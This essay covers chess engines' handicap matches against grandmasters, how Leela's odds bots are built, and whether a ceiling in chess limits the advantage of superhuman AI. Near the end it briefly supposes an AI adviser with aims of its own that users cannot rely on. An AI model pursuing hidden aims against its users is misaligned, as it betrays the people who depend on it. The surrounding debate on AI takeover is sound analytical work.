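Two grandmasters draw when they make few errors or fail to exploit each other's. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) describes the ninth game of the 2026 championship match as its most error-ridden and reports that Sindarov missed several chances to win. According to Lichess, Gukesh had a slight edge at moments when Sindarov played inaccurately. An engine with Sindarov's position would very probably have won.

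A calculation shows how much of the gap unpunished errors could explain. Suppose each of two grandmasters makes a losing mistake in 30 percent of their games, and the other exploits half of those mistakes. Ignoring games in which both make such a mistake, each player loses 15 percent of the games and the remaining 70 percent are draws. Against either player, an engine that exploited every mistake but did nothing to cause more of them would win 30 percent of the games and draw 70 percent, a lead of only 108 rating points.

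To lead by several hundred points, the engine must also give its opponent more chances to go wrong. If the grandmaster made a losing mistake in 90 percent of games, the engine would score 95 percent and lead by about 510 points. For that to happen over 40 moves, the risk of a losing mistake on each move would have to rise from about 0.9 percent to 5.6 percent. Such an increase is plausible if the engine keeps setting problems that another grandmaster would not find, since humans err much more often in difficult positions.

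### Komodo's handicap matches

With material odds, humans can score enough against engines for a short match to be informative. In January 2016, Komodo beat the grandmaster Victor Mikhalevski 5–1 in an odds match, according to *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*. Mikhalevski admitted that he had barely prepared.

Days later, Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, with a different handicap in each. In the first, Komodo played Black without its f-pawn, which it evaluated as a 1.5-pawn disadvantage. Nakamura drew three games and lost one. By November 2020, Komodo's successor KomodoDragon could give him two pawns in rapid games and win 6.5–1.5. Nakamura drew the first three of those games and lost the next five (*Dragon versus Nakamura*, 2020).

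In *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"*, Kaufman announced a 16-game rapid match in which Komodo would play Alex Lenderman without a knight but with some compensation, because full knight odds had already proved too large a handicap. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that KomodoDragon later won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 of its games against grandmasters at full knight odds, which is a third of the points.

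### Knight odds against Leela

Contributors to the Leela project have since built versions of the engine for odds games, and these play humans on Lichess. The table gives results at knight odds. Time limits are in minutes per player plus seconds added per move.

| Grandmaster | Date | Time limit | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | 3+2 | 4.5–1.5 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | 3+2 | 2–8 |
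| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Other limits, starting at 10+5 | 2.5–1.5 |
| Alex Lenderman | 2024 | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won comfortably at 3+2 and Liang lost heavily. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to a new network that the developers had trained for odds games between the two matches. Kaufman lists Liang at 2687 in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Liang could ask to change the time limit after every two games. He won none of the ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three at other time limits.

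Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds with a classical time limit. He was rated 2473, more than 200 points below Liang, but won the match with an hour per game. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman reports that Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the Leela team raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move, and Leela won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman accepts that the improvement may have been a coincidence. Leela was competitive when it started without its kingside knight but did worse without its queenside knight.

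The bot moves almost instantly at any time limit, so a slower game mainly helps the human. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* argues that extra time generally helps the weaker player much more than the one giving odds. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman estimated that 10+5 would make knight odds fair for Nakamura. Another contributor objected that this would require Nakamura to be 338 points stronger at 10+5 than at 3+2, the gap implied by a 14–2 score.

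Lenderman's heavy defeat does not fit the pattern, since he had more time than Liang did in his slower games. Lenderman's match was unofficial, and Liang's good result comes from only four games, so neither score reliably measures Leela's strength in rapid chess.

### Rook odds and larger handicaps

After losing at knight odds, Nakamura tried rook odds at 3+2, which Kaufman had expected to be about right for him. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 9.5–4.5, even though he had White in eight of the fourteen games. Other elite players have done no better in blitz. Between February and late 2025, the rook-odds bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 games against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) equates this result to a rating of about 2909.

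The Jerusalem event tested rook odds at 90+30. On 29 November 2025, players with an average rating of 2166 met at a chess club, which made cheating difficult, and played the bot over the internet for prize money. The bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games, for a performance rating of 2321. It used about as much time as in a blitz game and played up to twelve opponents at once. Many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength.

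The two rook-odds results differ by almost 600 points, which the Leela Chess Zero project attributes to the effect of the time limit at a high level of play. In Jerusalem, the bot performed at 2417 against titled players, about 100 points higher than against the whole field. Its settings let it repeat moves for an early draw if the opening goes badly, and weaker players tend to accept. The blitz figure is about 490 points higher than the result against titled players, close to the usual estimate of 500 for the difference between blitz and classical play.

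These games also show human errors that can go unnoticed in level games. With perfect play, an extra knight or rook is almost certainly enough to win, so a human who fails to win must have made a result-changing error or settled for a draw in a won position. Benjamin failed to win six of his eight classical games. The top-50 grandmasters failed to win 50 of their 59 blitz games with an extra rook. In Jerusalem, Lichess's analysis gave every human winner an accuracy of at least 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

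Engines have given even larger handicaps in blitz. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a match of at least 30 games against a bot that played without its queen, while the opponent played without the queenside knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot had scored over 86 percent against strong players after 300 games at limits such as 3+0, so Kaufman allowed 3+1. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won 20–14. The international master Felix Xie came closest of the others, losing 32–25. The extra second per move made a considerable difference because beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

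At full queen odds, humans need even less time to win. In one-minute games without added time, the queen-odds bot had won 338, drawn 50 and lost 58 against players rated over 3000 on Lichess's bullet scale by late January 2025. Lichess bullet ratings are far higher than FIDE ratings. Kaufman wrote that the best players could beat the bot if they had two minutes instead of one, or one second added per move. Nakamura drew his bullet match against it.

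Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that humans blunder too easily in blitz for the results to prove anything. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points worse at long time limits. He said the humans lost partly through tactical blunders and partly because they were outplayed over many moves, but that losing with an extra queen usually takes a fairly obvious blunder.

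### How the odds bots work

An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works poorly when the engine starts a rook down, because every continuation then evaluates as lost, which leaves little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one. Odds bots instead choose moves that give a fallible opponent the most chances to make mistakes.

Leela's developers first did this with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the network's estimated chances of a win, draw and loss for an assumed difference in rating. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares it to telling Leela that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the best way to win. For knight odds, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests a rating lead of 250 points. The search then favours positions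 where that lead should matter.

This worked less well with more pieces missing, because the network had learned from normal games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to treat missing bishops as if they were still there and neglected the squares those bishops would have guarded. The developers therefore trained a new network on knight-odds games between the older bot and an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network needed less search to choose reasonable moves and coped better with several missing pieces.

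The bots also avoid exchanging pieces. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, since the same deficit matters more when fewer pieces remain. The bots will even accept a worse position to keep the game complicated. Sadler writes that an odds-giver may have to sacrifice another pawn or two, because creating and maintaining tension matters much more than finding the best moves.

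Examining more positions helped an odds bot up to a point, but beyond that it made the bot play more like a normal engine and score worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) later solved this by limiting how much the search improves the opponent's predicted replies. For the bot's own moves, the search works as usual and concentrates on those that look best. For the opponent's moves, it does the same only until it has examined a set number of positions, then freezes the share of the search given to each reply and chooses later replies at random in those proportions.

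Suppose 30 percent of the early search goes to a natural-looking reply that deeper search shows is losing. An ordinary search would soon stop considering it. Joshi's search still assigns it a 30 percent probability, so the bot can aim for positions where the opponent is likely to play it.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, Joshi's search |
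|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

When increased from 800 to 20,000 nodes, the bot lost almost ten percentage points with ordinary search but gained 24 with Joshi's method. Joshi reports that the method added about 150 rating points against humans online.

The same change can lower the draw rate in level games. Most games were draws when Leela played itself at 1,000 nodes per move with ordinary search. About half were decisive when the search froze the opponent's replies after five to eight visits, and freezing them after a single visit produced more than 2.5 decisive games for every draw. Both sides were choosing moves that work only if the opponent errs, so the quality of play fell as the games became more decisive.

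A single rating cannot describe an odds bot's results both against humans at material odds and against Stockfish on level terms. The bot can beat humans from positions where Stockfish would lose, and still be weaker than Stockfish in level games, because it plays risky moves. A risky move can be the best practical chance when the bot is already losing, but may turn a draw into a loss from a level position against Stockfish.

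One participant in the discussion of Nakamura's matches thought the bots' style would probably not work well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, at least for odds games. In his team's tests, the bots did far better than any normal engine when giving odds to programs that imitate humans. He expected the bots' advantage to be smaller against conventional engines.

### Where the handicap becomes too large

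The limit depends mainly on how much time the human has. For classical games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2600 for an even match at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. The Elo formula then gives a grandmaster rated 2750 an expected score of about 70 percent at classical knight odds. At two-knight odds, the bot performed at only 1743 in five games in Jerusalem, three of them against young players, but Kaufman suspects that the fair rating is nearer 2000.

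In blitz, the bots can still beat elite grandmasters at rook odds. Giving a queen for a knight is close to the most they can concede, since Xiong won at those odds but most grandmasters who tried them did not. At full queen odds, an international master can expect a roughly even match in blitz, but against elite players the bots are competitive only in bullet.

The classical results also allow a rough estimate of the gap in level games, but the estimate depends heavily on how many rating points a knight is worth. Earlier tests between unrelated engines put a knight at about 700 points. If a bot without a knight plays at 2600, an engine with all its pieces would then play at about 3300, roughly 460 points above Carlsen. The Leela team's rule for comparing handicaps, about 70 points per pawn of material, would add only 210 points and put the engine at about 2810, slightly below Carlsen, which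 is clearly wrong. The rule may describe the difference between one large handicap and another, but removing the first piece lowers a top engine's rating by far more than 70 points per pawn.

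## What a ceiling in chess implies about greater intelligence

Elite humans play far below the best engines, and the best engines draw most of their level games against one another. Some people take these draws as a sign that greater intelligence soon stops paying, in chess and elsewhere. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best chess players are close to a ceiling.
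2. Close to a ceiling, extra skill wins few extra points.
3. Important activities outside chess have similar ceilings, and people are already close to them.
4. An AI far more intelligent than people would therefore have only a limited advantage over them.

Few writers defend every step of the argument. Those who write about chess ratings mostly stop after the second premise, and the best-known defenders of the conclusion consider chess a poor model for other activities.

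### The argument from chess ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten came closest to the full argument in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a Princeton CITP blog post arguing against an explosive growth in machine intelligence. Suppose a player makes a result-changing error on 1 percent of its moves and plays 50 moves per game. It averages one such error every two games, so at least half its games contain none. If chess is a draw, the player draws those games against a perfect opponent and at worst loses the rest, so it scores at least 25 percent. That puts it within about 200 rating points of perfect play.

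Felten used Regan's estimate of about 3600 for perfect play and put AlphaZero at about 3500. Top engine ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to level off within a few years. Stockfish's developers still report steady gains, but probably from games that start with openings that favor one side. The gains would be much smaller with ordinary openings, so Felten may have been roughly right about games that start level. He also treated the engine's error rate as fixed, but a player making the best use of the engine's weaknesses would look for positions where it errs more often.

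Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo ratings represents exponential improvement. Felten replied that this depends on the scale. If X = 10^(Elo/400), player A's expected score against B is X_A/(X_A + X_B). Using X gives the same predictions as Elo, but X grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points. He preferred Elo because chess organisations had chosen it long before the debate about AI. A commenter, Sami Liedes, answered that we can only learn from games which players are better, so growth on any such scale proves nothing about a general trend. Counting points won avoids this problem, because both scales predict the same score.

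Another commenter, Michael Morehouse, asked why machines that had stopped improving could not still transform the world, since people can make any number of copies. Felten answered that people could already make endless near-perfect chess machines, but had little reason to. Morehouse replied that a machine equally good at picking stocks would be different. A ceiling limits how well each copy performs, but the value of more copies depends on the task.

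Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, defends only the first premise in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* Friedel thinks no player will ever pass 4000, because a strong enough player can always keep the game drawn. That is a reason to expect a ceiling, but not a reason to put it at 4000. The article's graph levels off there because Friedel asked ChatGPT to draw it that way. One reader had extrapolated from draw rates around 2010 and got 3800, but now thinks that may be slightly too high.

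Beyond these examples, draw rates come up in debates about AI mostly in passing comments on internet forums. People who estimate the rating of perfect play have had little direct exchange with people who study advanced AI.

### Why greater intelligence might bring little

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on a ceiling in chess. They argue that the important question is how much power AI gives its users or itself, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools.

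In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that "most tasks aren't like chess". He and Kapoor think that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many tasks they expect a high "irreducible error", which no intelligence can remove because the events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

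In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior information processing helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A complex weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over longer periods small uncertainties grow until neither does better than a seasonal average. They expect the same of business and political strategy, which depend on many unpredictable people. They therefore think an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over human engineers than an AI chief executive would have over human chief executives.

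As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability. Men who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 above, but earned only a third as much. But executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, so ability may help people run larger firms. The tests also cover only the human range, and the best human chess players gave little idea of how well engines would play.

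Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, gives examples of tasks with little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. A brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as useful, because existing forks already provide most of the possible value. A superhuman prosecutor might face an equally superhuman defence lawyer, leaving the balance unchanged. Grace nevertheless guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability overall, and leaves open how high the rating of perfect chess might be.

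Advantages other than intelligence can also decide a contest. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, notes that AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started with equal forces. They estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so without its queen, AlphaZero should fall from 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster should easily beat it.

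Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that AlphaZero found no secret way to win. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could understand most of its moves. They expect a very intelligent AI designing a fusion power plant to work similarly, by running simulations and experiments more efficiently than people do. It would still have to obey the laws of physics and wait for the results.

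### Why small advantages can still matter

A small advantage in each game can decide a long match. Suppose a player beats a rival in 2 percent of games and draws the rest. By the Elo formula, its rating lead is only 7 points. It has about a 10 percent chance of winning a five-game match, but an 87 percent chance of winning a 100-game match. Small advantages also add up in games with luck and no draws, where a player who wins 55 percent of games will finish ahead in about 82 percent of 100-game matches.

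Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, using a match between Carlsen at his peak and the 2016 version of Komodo. The Elo formula gives Komodo 94 percent of the points. Branwen treats this as a 94 percent chance of winning each game, which gives Komodo a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Accounting for draws would make Komodo even more likely to win the match. If Carlsen drew 12 percent of the games and lost the rest, he would have to draw all five to avoid losing the match, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

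Chess games do not build on one another, because each starts from the same position. Outside chess, winners can often use their gains from one contest in the next. Branwen gives the example of an investor who earns one percentage point more than others each year. If the others earn nothing, this investor has 49 percent more money after 40 years. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would also benefit greatly by cutting its costs by 1 or 2 percent. The second premise therefore fails where small gains accumulate or where finishing slightly ahead wins the whole prize.

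Diminishing returns do not always lead to a low ceiling. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh points out that an AI could improve itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent, if the first improvement adds half its original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that other shrinking series, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grow without limit, and that any limit may be too far away to matter. Extrapolating engine ratings is difficult for the same reason, since shrinking gains alone do not show whether there is a limit or how far away it is.

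A slowdown may also come from the way people build an AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an AI might stop improving well below the limits of intelligence, for example because it has no way to train certain skills. A different method might then improve it further. In chess, Stockfish improved sharply when it began using a neural network.

Branwen also distinguishes the resources that greater intelligence requires from the effects it has. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever, and humans have 113 times as many as cats. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have remade much of the planet and driven many species to extinction. This is good evidence that greater intelligence can have enormous effects despite diminishing returns, though Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human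 power also depends on language and accumulated knowledge.

### Three different gaps

The argument from draws can easily confuse three gaps in playing strength:

| Gap | Evidence from chess | Closest question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elite human to engine | About 950 rating points, on separate scales | How would people fare without AI? |
| Engine to newer engine | About 45 points per version, or perhaps 9 to 15 from level openings | How would people with slightly older AI fare? |
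| Engine to perfect play | Unknown, but at most about 200 points if Regan's conjecture is right | How much further could AI improve? |

A high draw rate between engines is only weak evidence that they are close to perfect play, and it has no bearing on the gap between humans and engines. Even if Stockfish were perfect, it would still beat Carlsen in nearly every game.

Chess counts against the claim that people are already near the ceiling in the activities that matter to them. Branwen quotes Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, as being surprised by how far top grandmasters are from perfection. Elite players draw most of their games with one another, which could once have suggested that they had little left to learn. If the leading experts in another field perform about equally well, they may be near a limit, or they may share the same weaknesses.

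*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, uses the history of chess as a parallel for how their argument may age. It also says that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. If AI forecasters only matched the best human ones, it would be hard to tell whether both had reached a limit set by chance or the AI was still improving and about to overtake people.

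An engine can dominate people without being close to perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position where White has extra pieces but cannot make progress. A beginner can see it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search approaches the fifty-move limit. Leela makes the same mistake. These positions are too rare to help human opponents much, so the engines still win. The post suggests that an AI could similarly defeat people while still being worse than them at some tasks.

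### What makes a contest end in a draw

If chess is a draw from the starting position, it is because both sides have equal forces and White's first move is too small an advantage to force a win. Many other contests start unequally, and a small difference in skill can then matter much more. In Pohl's tests, changing the openings raised Stockfish's lead over the same opponent from 16 points to more than 90.

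A very unequal start has the opposite effect, because the side with the advantage wins whatever its skill. The example of AlphaZero without its queen depends on this effect, but time pressure matters more than the example suggests. If AlphaZero were rated 1500 without its queen, it would score about 0.3 percent of the points against a 2500 player. But in one-minute games, Leela's queen-odds bot scored 81 percent against players rated over 3000 on Lichess's bullet scale. The example probably holds for slow games, where humans make far fewer blunders. How large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome therefore depends on how much time the opponent has to think.

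Chess organisers also choose the starting position and make both sides take turns. Outside chess, one side may be able to choose when and where to compete, and could look for situations its opponent handles badly. The programs that beat KataGo did this by leading it into positions it misjudged. Speed helps a chess engine choose a better move but never lets it move twice in a row, whereas outside chess a faster side may act several times before its opponent can respond.

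Hidden information and luck can prevent the long run of safe moves that leads to a draw in chess, and hidden information can also give the more intelligent side a chance to work out what its opponent is hiding. But luck also lets a weaker side win some contests that it should lose, as in Regan's coin-toss version of chess. Greater intelligence is then more useful over a long series than in a single contest.

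The value of a draw also varies. In chess, it gives each player half a point. A company defending its computers only needs to keep attackers out, so a draw is nearly as good as a win. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI tools to prove mathematically that far more software is secure. If this worked, even a much more intelligent attacker might have no way in through that software. A ceiling helps the weaker side most when it has something to defend and can survive by avoiding serious errors, and much less when both sides want something only one can have, such as a market that a single firm will dominate.

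### Whether chess exaggerates the advantage of machines

Chess also suits machines unusually well. The rules never change, both players can see the whole position, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero could practise against itself millions of times without putting anyone at risk, and it needed only a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars, which also improve by collecting data as they drive, but which took more than two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes.

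Barak and Edelman add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is rarely possible in life. Learning also becomes harder when success depends on a long series of decisions. If each decision has a 5 percent chance of ruining a plan, only about 0.6 percent of plans with 100 decisions will succeed (0.95^100), so a learner that gets feedback only from successful plans would have very little to learn from.

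These are good reasons to expect slower progress in some other activities, but they do not show that people are near the limit there. If practice is slow and feedback is poor, human experts may be far from the best possible performance too. Overtaking them would then be harder for a machine, but it might have more room to improve once it had enough data or a good simulation.

Matt Clancy suggested that chess may be too restricted a game for radically new strategies to be discovered, in response to the argument that AlphaZero found none. Clancy proposed Go as a better test because it has many more possible strategies. If machines found more ideas that humans had missed in Go than in chess, that might mean greater intelligence is worth more in complex settings.

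Evidence from Go partly supports this. AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best humans was more than twice as large as AlphaZero's in chess, although the scarcity of draws in Go probably explains some of the difference. Branwen cites a 2021 study that found professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability per move. But strong Go programs had weaknesses that people could exploit, so a more complex game can also leave more room for machine errors.

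### People who use AI

People competing against AI will be able to use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use it. Barak and Edelman likewise compare an AI that pursues its own long-term plans with people who use AI for shorter tasks. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

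Chess gives this view some support. From the normal starting position, a person using last year's Stockfish could probably draw nearly every slow game against this year's version. But the person would do so by following the engine. Teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman presume the human would now add nothing. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared.

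The wider evidence is similar. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that AI help improved human performance on average, but that people and AI working together did no better, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person may therefore bring little improvement when an AI is clearly better at a task. Safety and accountability can still be good reasons to keep people in charge, whether or not doing so improves performance.

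The ceiling argument is most convincing when both sides have AI of similar quality, the weaker side can survive by avoiding mistakes, and its AI reliably serves its interests. Stockfish always searches for the best moves for whoever is using it. If an AI adviser had aims of its own, its users could not count on it to protect them from defeat the way a correspondence player can count on an engine to help secure a draw.

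Edwards sees the draws in correspondence chess as a warning about jobs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he predicts that the professions of accountants, doctors, lawyers and others will come under stress within a decade, because most of them now have AI tools like those used in chess. Human skill became less valuable in correspondence chess as play approached a ceiling, because players with good engines could draw almost every game without much skill of their own.
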